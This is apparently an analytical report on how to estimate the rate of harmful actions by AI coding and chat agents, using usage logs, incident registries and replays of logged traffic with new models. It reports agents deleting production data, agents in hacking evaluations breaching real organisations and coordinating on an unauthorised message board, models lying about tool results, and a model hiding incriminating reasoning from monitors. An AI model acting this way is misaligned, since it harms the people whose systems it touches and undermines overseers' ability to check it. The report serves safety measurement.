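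Stratifying by expertise alone would attribute to users some differences that partly come from their tasks and models. Experts triggered 2.4 times as many actions per prompt as novices. When Anthropic controlled for the type of work, the task's value, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, each step on the five-point expertise scale added 9%. Four steps compound to about 41%, which is less than half of the original gap on a logarithmic scale.

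*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers' habits, found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities. It also found that developers who watch the agent's output and interrupt when needed review approval requests less closely. Two developers with the same "ask first" setting and the same task could therefore scrutinize an agent very differently, but a log that records only the setting would group them together.

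People also keep some tasks for themselves. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes this attitude to installing drivers and changing system settings, which a cautious practitioner would probably do by hand. When the person takes the dangerous step, the agent has no opportunity to take it, even if the type of task suggests it would.

#### How fast the mix changes

Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February 2026. If existing users auto-approved 40% of their sessions and newcomers 20%, and both groups ran equal numbers of sessions, the overall auto-approval rate would have fallen from 40% to 30% without anyone changing their habits. It would have risen again as the newcomers gained experience and auto-approved more, even if the agent stayed the same.

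In Anthropic's data, the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January, then shortened somewhat. Anthropic suggests that new users may have changed the distribution, and that people returning from holiday may have switched from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. The earlier growth was smooth across model releases, which is one reason the researchers doubt that better models explain all of it.

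The types of work also changed between October and April. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, while the share spent operating software (deploying it, configuring it, running pipelines) rose from 14% to 21%. Agents are most likely to hold production credentials when operating software. If 10% of those sessions contained an opportunity to delete production data, compared with 1% of all others (both rates are invented), the change in work alone would have raised the average opportunity rate by 28%, from 2.26% to 2.89%. Shifts this large could produce a Simpson's reversal in a before-and-after comparison.

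The June study covers only interactive sessions, but Anthropic says a substantial share of activity is non-interactive. This is a serious gap for estimating opportunities, because an agent in an automated pipeline usually has nobody to ask.

### Risky actions occur in a few places

For the API sample, Claude scored each tool call for risk, from 1 (no consequences if something goes wrong) to 10 (potentially substantial harm), and for autonomy on a similar scale. The researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged each cluster's scores. The vast majority of calls were low-risk, and few clusters scored high on both measures. Automated checks on whether a system is running scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Deploying fixes to live web applications, the listed cluster closest to the database example,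 scored 4.8 for autonomy and 3.6 for risk.

This is some evidence that opportunities for serious harm are very uneven, and multiplying two averages is least accurate when they are. The length of turns also suggests this, because the longest turn in a thousand lasts about 60 times as long as the median one, and an agent that runs for longer has more chances to do damage.

The data are least reliable at the high-risk end of the scale. Anthropic's riskiest listed cluster, which scores 6.0 for risk and 8.0 for autonomy, consists of attempts to steal access keys disguised as ordinary development. Anthropic believes that many such calls are security evaluations, but it can't separate tests from production use. Removing the tests would make ordinary deployments look safer, but an analyst most needs to count any real attacks hidden among them.

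#### What the clusters leave out

None of these figures measures propensity. The risk score reflects what could go wrong with an action, whether or not somebody asked for the action. An agent that held production credentials in 1,000 episodes and never touched the database would add nothing to the count of irreversible calls, despite having 1,000 opportunities. To learn about propensity, a developer would need to examine what the agent did at each opportunity, or replay recorded episodes with a new model.

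Averaging within clusters also hides whether the riskiest calls are the least supervised. If 95 calls in 100 score 1 for risk and the other five score 10, the cluster's mean is 1.45, which is below the 1.7 that Anthropic gives for a cluster of agents sending meeting reminders. The agent might have made those five dangerous calls without supervision, but separate averages for risk and autonomy can't show that. A chart of cluster averages shows how risk and autonomy vary together between clusters but, by the law of total covariance, omits any relationship within them.

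The system also drops clusters with too few distinct calls or customers, to protect privacy. An agent that migrates databases for a few companies might not appear, even if it could destroy a lot of data.

Sampling by tool call causes a separate distortion, because an episode with 200 calls is 40 times as likely to supply a given call as an episode with five. Anthropic acknowledges that this overrepresents deployments with many sequential calls, such as coding. As a result, the opportunity rate per call can be very different from the rate per episode. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 episodes, 625 are customer-service jobs with five calls each and 375 are coding jobs with 200 calls each. If every customer-service job ends with an email that can't be recalled, and the coding jobs do nothing irreversible, then 625 of 78,125 calls are irreversible. That is 0.8%, the share Anthropic found in its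 sample, yet 62.5% of episodes contain an irreversible action. If four of the coding jobs made all 625 irreversible calls instead, the share of calls would still be 0.8%, but the share of episodes would be 0.4%.

An analyst who knows each episode's length can correct for the overrepresentation of long episodes by weighting each sampled call by one divided by that length. Anthropic could do this for Claude Code but not for the API. A company needs its own logs to do the same, but according to *From Delegation to Action Approval*, only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did.

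### How automatic approval changes both factors

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of manual approval prompts, and warns of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve.

The 93% acceptance rate is an average over prompts, most of them presumably harmless, so it is weak evidence of how well users catch serious mistakes. If one prompt in 1,000 is for a destructive command that nobody wanted, a user who rejects 7% of prompts could be rejecting all of those commands or none. The incident rate depends on how often people accept the harmful requests, and Anthropic gives no figure for that.

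In auto mode, reading files and editing files inside the project need no review. Other actions, including shell commands and connections to outside services, go to an automated classifier. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve an action. If the classifier refuses, it gives the agent the reason, and the agent looks for a safer method. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, a person has to step in.

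Let a be the probability that the agent attempts the harmful action at an opportunity, and m the probability that whoever checks the action lets it through. Propensity, which counts only actions the agent completes, is then

p = a·m

When the checks are bypassed, m, the share of overreaching actions they miss, is 1. For auto mode, Anthropic estimated m from 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them, but with so few cases the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an Anthropic employee had refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the sample leaves out any overreach that nobody noticed.

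Multiplying a by m repeats the original problem on a smaller scale, because both can vary with the situation. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A request to "clean up" a code change, for instance, doesn't authorise overwriting the project's history. Requests that come close to authorising an action probably also make the agent more likely to attempt it, so a and m would rise together. The 17% miss rate already reflects this, at least for Anthropic's staff, because the researchers measured it on actions that the agent really attempted. The classifier missed only 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. Using that figure for ordinary overreach would understate the propensity by a factor of three.

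Suppose that the example company moves all its full-access episodes to auto mode, and that the 17% holds for deletions. Deletions in those episodes fall from 40 to 6.8 per 100,000 company episodes, and the total falls from 42.9 to 9.7. Then engineers who used to approve each command switch to auto mode for convenience, moving 15% of all episodes from ask-first. If they keep giving the agent the same jobs, those episodes rarely contain an opportunity and the total barely changes. But if they also give it the credentials and kinds of work that full-access episodes involve, the total rises to 30.0. Shifting about a quarter of all episodes this way would cancel the benefit. Testing the classifier would not reveal the increase, because its accuracy would not change.

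Anthropic recommends auto mode mainly for people who would otherwise bypass the checks. It says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully, and that it doesn't replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure. Whether auto mode raises or lowers risk therefore depends on which of these groups a company's episodes come from. Anthropic's decision in August to make auto mode the default on several plans would draw episodes from both groups.

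#### Cursor's figures

Cursor, the company whose agent deleted the PocketOS database, has a similar product called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that only a small share of actions reach the company's classifier, because allowlists and sandboxes already cover many of them. The classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats are interrupted at least once. Some business customers had previously seen about 40% of actions blocked.

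A company that counted blocked actions as near misses would mostly be counting false alarms. Anthropic's classifier wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary calls in a sample of 10,000, or about 40 calls. That rate can't be compared with Cursor's 4%, which mixes dangerous and harmless actions and covers only actions that other rules had not already settled. Gomes and McPeak don't report a miss rate, which is the figure needed for the propensity. They tested Cursor's classifier on 6,122 labelled actions from about 12 hours of employees' sessions, and added invented cases because the worst actions were too rare in normal use.

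These figures come from the companies that sell the products, and their own employees supplied much of the test data. A customer whose staff write vaguer instructions, or whose production systems are easier to reach, could see quite different results.

Auto-review is on by default for new Cursor users, while existing users have to switch it on. In Anthropic's February data, by contrast, long-standing users gave the agent more freedom. Whether experienced users give an agent more or less autonomy can therefore depend on the product's default, and using account age to estimate permission level could give wrong results as soon as that default changed.

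The permission level a user selects may not be the one that applies. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, asked the user by default, but both also appeared to use AI to review some actions. In one product, users could not turn this review off without allowing every action or revoking access to the tool. ChatGPT's automatic checks, by contrast, refused an action even after the user had vouched for it. In Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, older sessions kept the permissions a user had granted, but new sessions did not inherit them. A log would need to record who or what approved each action, as well as the selected setting.

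### Incident records have harms but no exposure

Usage records count activity but contain few confirmed harms. Incident catalogues record more harms but not how much agents were used overall. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, 184 of 487 records involve realized harm. Its compilers, whose employer sells agent-security products, warn against reading that share as the risk of deploying an agent.

The registry began with 602 candidates from 17 kinds of source, including press reports, security advisories and court records, and duplicates were merged. Each event has one record, whether it harmed one customer or thousands. Like the reports on PocketOS and Replit, the registry does not count harmless episodes. Suppose it contained nine deletions by fully autonomous agents and one by an agent that had to ask permission. The autonomous agents would be more dangerous if both kinds had run equally often,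 but safer if the autonomous agents had run 20 times as often.

The compilers warn that records at different levels of autonomy reached the registry by very different routes, which may explain part of the apparently strong effect of autonomy. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI system took the action, the share with realized harm rises from 8% for assistants to 54% for fully autonomous systems. Responsible disclosures and research demonstrations, which almost never involve realized harm, make up 76 of the 83 assistant records, compared with 26 of the 59 fully autonomous records.

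The last column of the table uses the registry's published counts to standardize every group to the mix of disclosure routes in all 336 records. This shows how much of the pattern depends on differences in that mix.

| Autonomy in the event | Records | With realized harm | Share | Share on the same disclosure mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 83 | 7 | 8% | 23% |
| Asks for approval | 25 | 2 | 8% | 28% |
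| Semi-autonomous | 169 | 40 | 24% | 22% |
| Fully autonomous | 59 | 32 | 54% | 32% |

The range shrinks from 46 percentage points to 10, and the semi-autonomous systems now have the lowest share. The compilers' version of this calculation, on all 487 records, gives 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Neither result shows that autonomy is harmless. The approval group's 28% is based on only two records, one from an attack in the wild and one from a failure without an attacker, and both involved harm. Standardizing also can't supply the missing number of episodes, so even a perfectly balanced comparison would only describe which disclosed cases were harmful.

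A single source can also change the overall share of records with realized harm. One security research site supplied 75 of the 336 records, none with realized harm. Excluding it raises the share from 24% to 31%, and excluding the ten largest sources raises it to 40%.

The registry can still help an evaluator choose what to test. It contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, and 87 of them caused real harm. The compilers compared these failures with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases in which an attacker plants instructions in the data an agent reads. A propensity measured on InjecAgent therefore covers none of the situations behind those 92 failures. The records are much less useful for stratifying by permission level. The compilers could not establish what tools and access the agent had in any of the 487 cases, and for 390 their sources did not record whether a safeguard had held.

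### Breaches during laboratory tests

In July 2026, three organisations found that AI agents had acted against real outside targets during tests of their hacking ability that were meant to stay inside closed environments. In these few episodes, the agents had wide freedom and an instruction to attack something, and the testers had reduced or removed the safeguards that protect ordinary users.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs, in three incidents, ended with unauthorized access to real organisations' systems, a rate of about 4.3 per 100,000 runs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in a single evaluation, spread across 10 of its 122 runs (8.2%).

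AISI's rate is about 1,900 times as high as Anthropic's, but the two don't measure the same thing. Anthropic divided by every run it reviewed, whereas AISI divided by the runs of the one evaluation that went wrong. Four of Anthropic's six runs came from the same scenario. If the company had run that scenario 100 times, for example, its rate there would be 4%. The numerators differ too. Anthropic counted successful intrusions, but AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, says that the agents' attempts failed and that the institute knows of no real-world harm. (The paper also spreads the 122 runs over two challenges, where AISI's summary mentions one.)

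Neither rate applies to a company's coding agent. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that neither of the models AISI named, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, is on sale in the configuration AISI tested. Anthropic says its deployed safeguards would have blocked what its models did. Anthropic had also told the models they had no internet access, so for much of the time they mistook real systems for part of the exercise. An estimate for ordinary customers should leave these runs out, but an estimate of the harm a laboratory's own work could cause should put them in a separate stratum, because a tiny share of the laboratory's episodes accounts for all of these incidents.

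The third case, at OpenAI, shows how uneven the risk can be within one evaluation. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to an internal research model, which compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The evaluation had 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had solved before. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on a message board they had set up without permission, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to appear there as any other task. OpenAI also found that agents using very large amounts of reasoning were the main drivers, so a stratum defined only as "cybersecurity evaluation" would mix runs with very different risks.

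The 47 measures involvement, which includes discussing a task without breaking into a system, so it is not a ratio of incident rates. Agents that should have worked separately also used the message board to share discoveries and adopted one another's goals, so their runs were not independent. The expected number of harmful runs still equals the sum over strata of opportunities times propensity, but a confidence interval that treats each run as a separate trial would be much too narrow, because one agent's discovery could raise the propensity in hundreds of other runs at once.

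## What replaying logged traffic with a new model shows

Evaluators can estimate a new model's incident rate directly by putting it into a random sample of real situations from logged traffic and counting how often it misbehaves. They then don't have to combine propensities from test suites, which use scenes that researchers chose, with deployment records, which show how often each kind of work occurs but not how the new model would behave in it.

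Most of the published evidence on replay comes from OpenAI, which calls its version *deployment simulation*. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. The researchers draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. For each message they keep the conversation up to that point, called the *prefix*, and discard the rest.
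2. The unreleased model writes the next response to each prefix, in a setting as close to the real product as the researchers can make it.
3. An automated audit searches these responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking.
4. A grading model with fixed instructions labels each response. The share of responses with a given label is the forecast for that kind of misbehaviour.
5. After the release, the same grading model labels a sample of the new model's real responses, and the researchers compare the two rates.

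The notation 5.4→5.2 means GPT-5.4 answering prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic. Both are versions of the model behind ChatGPT, and GPT-5.4 directly followed GPT-5.2 in the series studied.

### Why there is nothing to multiply

Let o(h) be the chance that the model has an opportunity when it responds to prefix h, and p(h) the chance that it then takes the harmful action. The forecast estimates the average of o(h)·p(h) over all prefixes. This is the sum Σ w·o·p from the earlier derivation, with each prefix as its own stratum. Multiplying two averages loses the covariance because it averages o and p separately. A replay keeps the covariance because opportunities occur in their natural proportions, each paired with the propensity for its own prefix.

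If the example company replayed 100,000 whole episodes, it would find about 43 deletions, which matches the true rate. If half of the full-access episodes were the riskier database maintenance described earlier, it would find 59, including the 16 that stratifying by permission level missed. The company would not need to record permission levels or choose variables to stratify by.

Replaying the same prefixes with both the old and the new model also standardizes the comparison, using the old model's traffic as the reference mix.

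However, a replay doesn't measure opportunity and propensity separately. A low rate could mean that the model rarely does harm when it has the chance or that it rarely had the chance, and a company about to widen its agent's permissions needs to know which. OpenAI also calculates its rates per response rather than per episode, so long conversations count for more, as they did in Anthropic's sample of tool calls.

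### How well the forecasts did

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate speech, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a tool's results.

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. The researchers registered a first set on March 6, 2026, improved their software after the model's release, and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 forecasts retrospectively.

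The replay method was compared with two simpler ones. One is based on *Challenging Prompts*, a test set that OpenAI already used, made of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. The other uses the old model's rates as the prediction for the new model.

#### Predicting the direction of change

Challenging Prompts covers nine of the content categories, so three releases give 27 comparisons. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in seven (54%).

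That gap depends heavily on one category. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model had zero failures on the test set, so the set couldn't detect a change. Without extremism, replay gets nine of ten right and Challenging Prompts gets seven. Over all 27 comparisons, replay gets 20 right and Challenging Prompts 16. A developer can't know before a release which categories will change by a factor of 1.5, although getting the direction of a small change wrong does less harm.

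#### Predicting the rate

The table gives some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Category | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
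| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation's clearest success was lying about tools, where the rate tripled and the simulation predicted the new rate almost exactly. But over all 20 categories, it did no better than repeating the previous rate. It was more accurate in 11, and the registered test of its average accuracy gave p = 0.66 (a value near zero would have been evidence of an advantage). Calculated from the published rates, the median error was a factor of about 1.5 for both methods, and the largest was a factor of 21 for the simulation and about 5 for the previous rate.

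The simulation was more useful where behaviour changed. It was a better predictor than the previous rate in eight of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Williams and colleagues suggest that their software has a fixed bias, which matters most when behaviour has not changed.

The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than Challenging Prompts is weaker than the headline result suggests. The forecasts that the researchers registered before the release gave p = 0.13, the blind revision gave 0.006, and the final analysis gave 0.047, after the team corrected an error that had put Challenging Prompts at a disadvantage. The researchers say the final result should not count as confirmatory. They also found that they had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, and correcting it helped to raise p for the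 comparison with the previous rate from 0.20 to 0.66.

Each of these comparisons is between two sets of grades. If the grading model wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a category with a true rate of 1 per 100,000 will show up as 11 per 100,000 both in the forecast and after release. The forecast would match the measured rate but be eleven times too high.

#### Calculator hacking

The worst forecast was for *calculator hacking*, in which the model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the researchers report that their automated audit would have found it before that release. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation predicted that the rate would fall by more than 80%, to 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, when it actually tripled to 35.2.

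This example shows that a test can find a behaviour without accurately estimating its rate. A sample of 200,000 responses will contain a few cases of a common failure even if the estimated rate is several times too low. But a developer who had relied on the GPT-5.4 forecast would have thought the problem was nearly solved.

### Separating a change in traffic from a flaw in the simulation

A forecast can fail because the new model's users bring different conversations, or because the simulated setting differs from the real product. Once GPT-5.4 was in use, the researchers could separate these by having it replay its own traffic:

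forecast ÷ actual rate = (5.4→5.2 ÷ 5.4→5.4) × (5.4→5.4 ÷ actual rate)

The first ratio compares the same model in the same simulated setting on two sets of conversations, so it isolates the effect of the change in traffic. The second compares the same model on the same kind of traffic in the simulation and in the real product, so it isolates the effect of the test environment. If the change in traffic halved a forecast and the test environment doubled it, the forecast would be correct only because the two errors cancelled.

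The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The 21-fold error on calculator hacking therefore includes an environment error of at least eightfold. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated responses with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed.

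The factor of 2.5 also measures how much a change in traffic can move a rate while the model stays the same. In the example company, the move toward full access multiplied the old version's incident rate by a similar factor, 2.9. But the 2.5 comes from a single release, and ChatGPT's users weren't granting the model new access to their systems. A change in permissions could move the rate much more.

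A developer can measure the second ratio before a release by having the old model replay its own traffic. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this for its GPT-5.6 Sol forecasts. GPT-5.5's simulated rates differed from its real ones by a median factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour. OpenAI then compared GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated rates with GPT-5.5's simulated rates, rather than with rates from real use, so that errors common to both simulations would cancel. These errors cancel only if the simulated setting distorts both models' behaviour by the same factor. That might not hold for a behaviour like calculator hacking, which depends on how a particular model uses a particular tool.

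#### Rates that move without a new model

Williams and colleagues also tracked the rates week by week while the model stayed the same. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median variation between successive models. Above the 75th percentile, the variation between models was larger, so the biggest changes tended to come with new models.

Much of the weekly movement could have causes other than a change in users or tasks. OpenAI updated the model's standing instructions and made other adjustments during these periods. Small samples could also explain some of the movement. The team had about 200,000 GPT-5.1 conversations over four weeks, or about 50,000 a week. A category with 10 cases per 100,000 conversations would produce about five cases a week, and chance could easily make that three or seven.

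Whatever their cause, these swings undermine a common kind of safety claim. Suppose a vendor finds that a harm rate fell by a third from the month before a release to the month after. If the rate often moves that much between months with the same model, the comparison gives almost no evidence about the release's effect. The vendor would need to show the earlier swings alongside the fall, or replay both models on the same conversations. A tripling like the one in lying about tools is much harder to attribute to such swings.

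The weekly variation also affects which conversations to replay. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts.

### Replaying coding agents

The results so far come from chat, where the model can do little damage by itself. A coding agent is harder to replay because its tools read and change systems outside the conversation. Evaluators often can't rebuild those systems as they were, and letting an unreleased model act on live ones could cause the harm they want to forecast.

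Williams and colleagues used a second language model to simulate the tools' replies. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex sessions by OpenAI employees. The second model had access to the original session and a database of past tool calls with their replies. It could also run commands in a copy of the code from the time of the session, and it had read-only access to network services.

In the realism test, a judge model saw a prefix with two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6% of the time. With all of it, the judge did so 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, its misbehaviour rates were also similar to those in the real sessions.

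Simulated replies that are realistic on average may not be enough, because serious incidents are rare. The original session helps most when the new model does what the old one did, and much less when it takes a different path. If the new model looks for credentials the old one never touched, the log doesn't show whether they exist or work, so the model simulating the replies has to make that up. Its reply determines whether the agent gets an opportunity to delete the database.

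The sample may also underrepresent dangerous work, because the researchers could use only sessions for which they had the full state of the code. Sessions that mostly changed remote databases or cloud services were presumably harder to reconstruct, and an agent is most likely to hold production credentials in those sessions.

#### Later forecasts for agents

OpenAI has since used the method for two releases. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the replays predicted more actions at severity level 3 than for GPT-5.5. OpenAI defines this level as behaviour that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored real internal use, but gives no figures. Some of the prefixes came from an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which should have made the forecast easier.

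OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the more detailed results, from replaying the same 54,218 internal Codex tasks with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's runs received 34 flags at severity 3 or higher (0.063%), and Sol's received 73 (0.135%). These rates are the closest published figures to the incident rate in the running example, though the flags also cover other serious actions, such as uploading sensitive data or disabling monitoring. Because both models ran the same tasks, a change in episode mix can't explain the difference. Chance is also an unlikely explanation, since the usual 95% interval for the reduction is about 30% to 70%.

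Although Astra was flagged less often overall, it was flagged more often for searching for credentials. For a company whose agents work close to production systems, that one category could matter more than the total.

The halving is less certain because the models sometimes showed awareness that they might be in a test. Chat replays had closely resembled real use, with a detector classifying 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for every conventional test suite. In the Codex replays, Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of runs, against 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. The gap between the models remained, at about 57%, when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model expressed such awareness, but this check can't detect awareness that a model doesn't put into words.

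OpenAI also identified misbehaviour by reading each model's written reasoning. In separate tests, it found that Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in that reasoning, so the monitor may have missed some of Astra's misbehaviour. OpenAI describes the result as a signal about risk within the company rather than a direct measure of safety for outside customers.

OpenAI's figures have had little outside checking. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, for example, repeats them without testing them. OpenAI has also not always completed the fifth step of its own method. After the GPT-5.5 forecasts, it changed its software so much that it judged a fair comparison with the real rates not feasible.

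### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's traffic because the conversations are private, so Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators offered users free access to older OpenAI models in exchange for permission to publish the transcripts. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote new final responses for 100,000 of these conversations.

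Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private traffic. They correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a fair result for conversations two or three years old, and it suggests that many ordinary chat failures don't depend very strongly on the exact mix of conversations.

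The average doesn't show how sharply the errors differ between kinds of failure. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, ran a wider version with five models and identified six categories they considered most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. The errors in these six were about 37 times as large as in the others. About two-thirds of their WildChat sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Conversations like these give even a dishonest model few chances to misreport a long piece of work.

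A replay is no more representative than the conversations it uses. It preserves the relation between opportunity and propensity within those conversations, but if they lack the kind of episode that contains most of the opportunities, the estimate leaves out most of the harm. Calculator hacking is a partial exception, since GPT-5.1 did it on WildChat conversations at a rate similar to the real one.

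### What a replay leaves out

OpenAI's private sample had similar gaps. The main experiments excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, the API, Codex, OpenAI's employees, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. This removed many of the settings in which a model has wide permissions. If the excluded traffic were 10% of all use and had ten times the incident rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.9 times the forecast, even if the simulation were perfect.

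Replays also use the old model's users and the permissions they had granted. Deployment records suggest that people may give a new version harder tasks or more access. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence of robustness to a sudden, large change in what a model can do or access. Replaying GPT-5.4's traffic after its release showed how much the change in users had mattered, but the forecast had already been used by then.

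#### Opportunities that the new agent creates

The method simulates only the next response. A coding agent's response can include many tool calls, but it still starts from a situation that the old model and its user produced. Simulating several turns gave no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, though agents that create their own opportunities could be an exception.

Suppose a new agent has a 1% chance of loading production credentials it doesn't need at each turn of a ten-turn session, and keeps them once loaded. In any turn with the credentials loaded, it has a 1% chance of deleting data. The old agent never loaded credentials unnecessarily, so no recorded prefix contains them. A replay finds a deletion only when the new agent loads the credentials and deletes data in the same turn, which happens in about 1 turn in 10,000. In real use, the agent still has any credentials it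 loaded in earlier turns. The probability that it has them by turn t is 1 − 0.99^t, which averages 5.3% over the ten turns, so it deletes data in about 5.3 turns in 10,000. The replay underestimates the deletion rate by a factor of about five, even though every response it simulated was realistic.

Replaying logged runs could also miss how agents behave in groups. Runs recorded before the agents in OpenAI's July evaluation set up their unauthorised message board would not have contained messages from it, so replaying those runs one at a time could not have shown how agents would respond to those messages.

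#### Harms too rare for the sample

Replays, like incident counts, also need large samples to detect rare failures. Even with about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations, the researchers could commit only to detecting new kinds of misbehaviour that occur in at least 3 of every 100,000 responses. The first example in this report, an agent that deletes data in one episode in 50,000, falls below that threshold. Replaying 54,218 such episodes, as many as the tasks OpenAI used for Astra, would find about one deletion on average, and none about a third of the time.

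Replaying a random sample is accurate because the sample contains opportunities in their natural proportion, but this also makes the method inefficient for rare harms, since nearly all of the replays contain no opportunity. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from prefixes where misbehaviour is likely, then correcting for the uneven sampling. The evaluator would then need strata again, because they would have to decide in advance which kinds of prefix are risky and know how common each kind is.

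## Comparisons that changed after stratifying: coding agents and driver assistance

Replay can give two models identical work, but comparisons based on public records lack this control because people had already decided which agent did which job. Studies of coding agents' *pull requests* show how much this matters. A pull request is a proposed set of code changes that a project's maintainers either merge or leave out.

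The studies draw on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026), which contains 932,791 pull requests that five agents had opened on the code-hosting site GitHub by August 1, 2025. It also includes reviews, commits (saved sets of changes) and other details for 33,596 of these, from projects with more than 100 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity.

### One agent produced the pooled gap

*Beyond Simpson's Paradox* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines whether maintainers merge an agent's pull request more often when a person has worked on it. It uses a "Co-Authored-By" trailer, a line in a commit message that credits a second author, as the marker of human involvement. Maintainers merged 53.8% of the 10,764 requests with a trailer and 79.8% of the 22,832 without one, so human help appears to reduce the chance of a merge.

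The gaps within each agent look quite different. (Copilot is GitHub's own agent, and Devin comes from the company Cognition.)

| Agent | Requests | Share with a trailer | Merged, with trailer | Merged, without | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 1.2% | 78.3% | 82.6% | −4.4 |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 89.4% | 47.4% | 6.2% | +41.2 |
| Devin | 4,827 | 95.9% | 55.1% | 21.6% | +33.5 |
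| Cursor | 1,541 | 69.8% | 66.3% | 62.7% | +3.7 |
| Claude Code | 459 | 76.7% | 60.2% | 55.1% | +5.1 |

Codex opened 64.9% of all the requests, rarely used the trailer and had most of its work merged. It therefore opened about 94% of the requests without a trailer and 2% of those with one, while Copilot and Devin opened 84% of those with one. The pooled comparison effectively compares Codex with the other two agents. Excluding Codex, the merge rates are about 53% with a trailer and 33% without, a gap of +20 points.

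Codex's gap is also negative, so this is not a strict Simpson's reversal, although the confidence intervals for Codex, Cursor and Claude Code all include zero. Yu and colleagues use a looser definition, which requires only that most strata disagree with the pooled figure. Standardizing both groups to the dataset's mix of agents gives a gap of +8.3 points. This is much smaller than the Copilot and Devin figures suggest, because Codex makes up almost two-thirds of that mix.

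The same records provide a check on multiplying averages because they include the actual share of requests that both carried a trailer and were merged. A trailer appears on 32.0% of requests, and maintainers merged 71.5% of all requests. Multiplying the two predicts a share of 22.9%, but the actual share is 17.2%. The product is a third too high because the agents that use trailers most have the lowest merge rates. Multiplying the two rates within each agent and adding up the results gives 16.4%, which is about 5% too low.

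### The first stratified answer was confounded too

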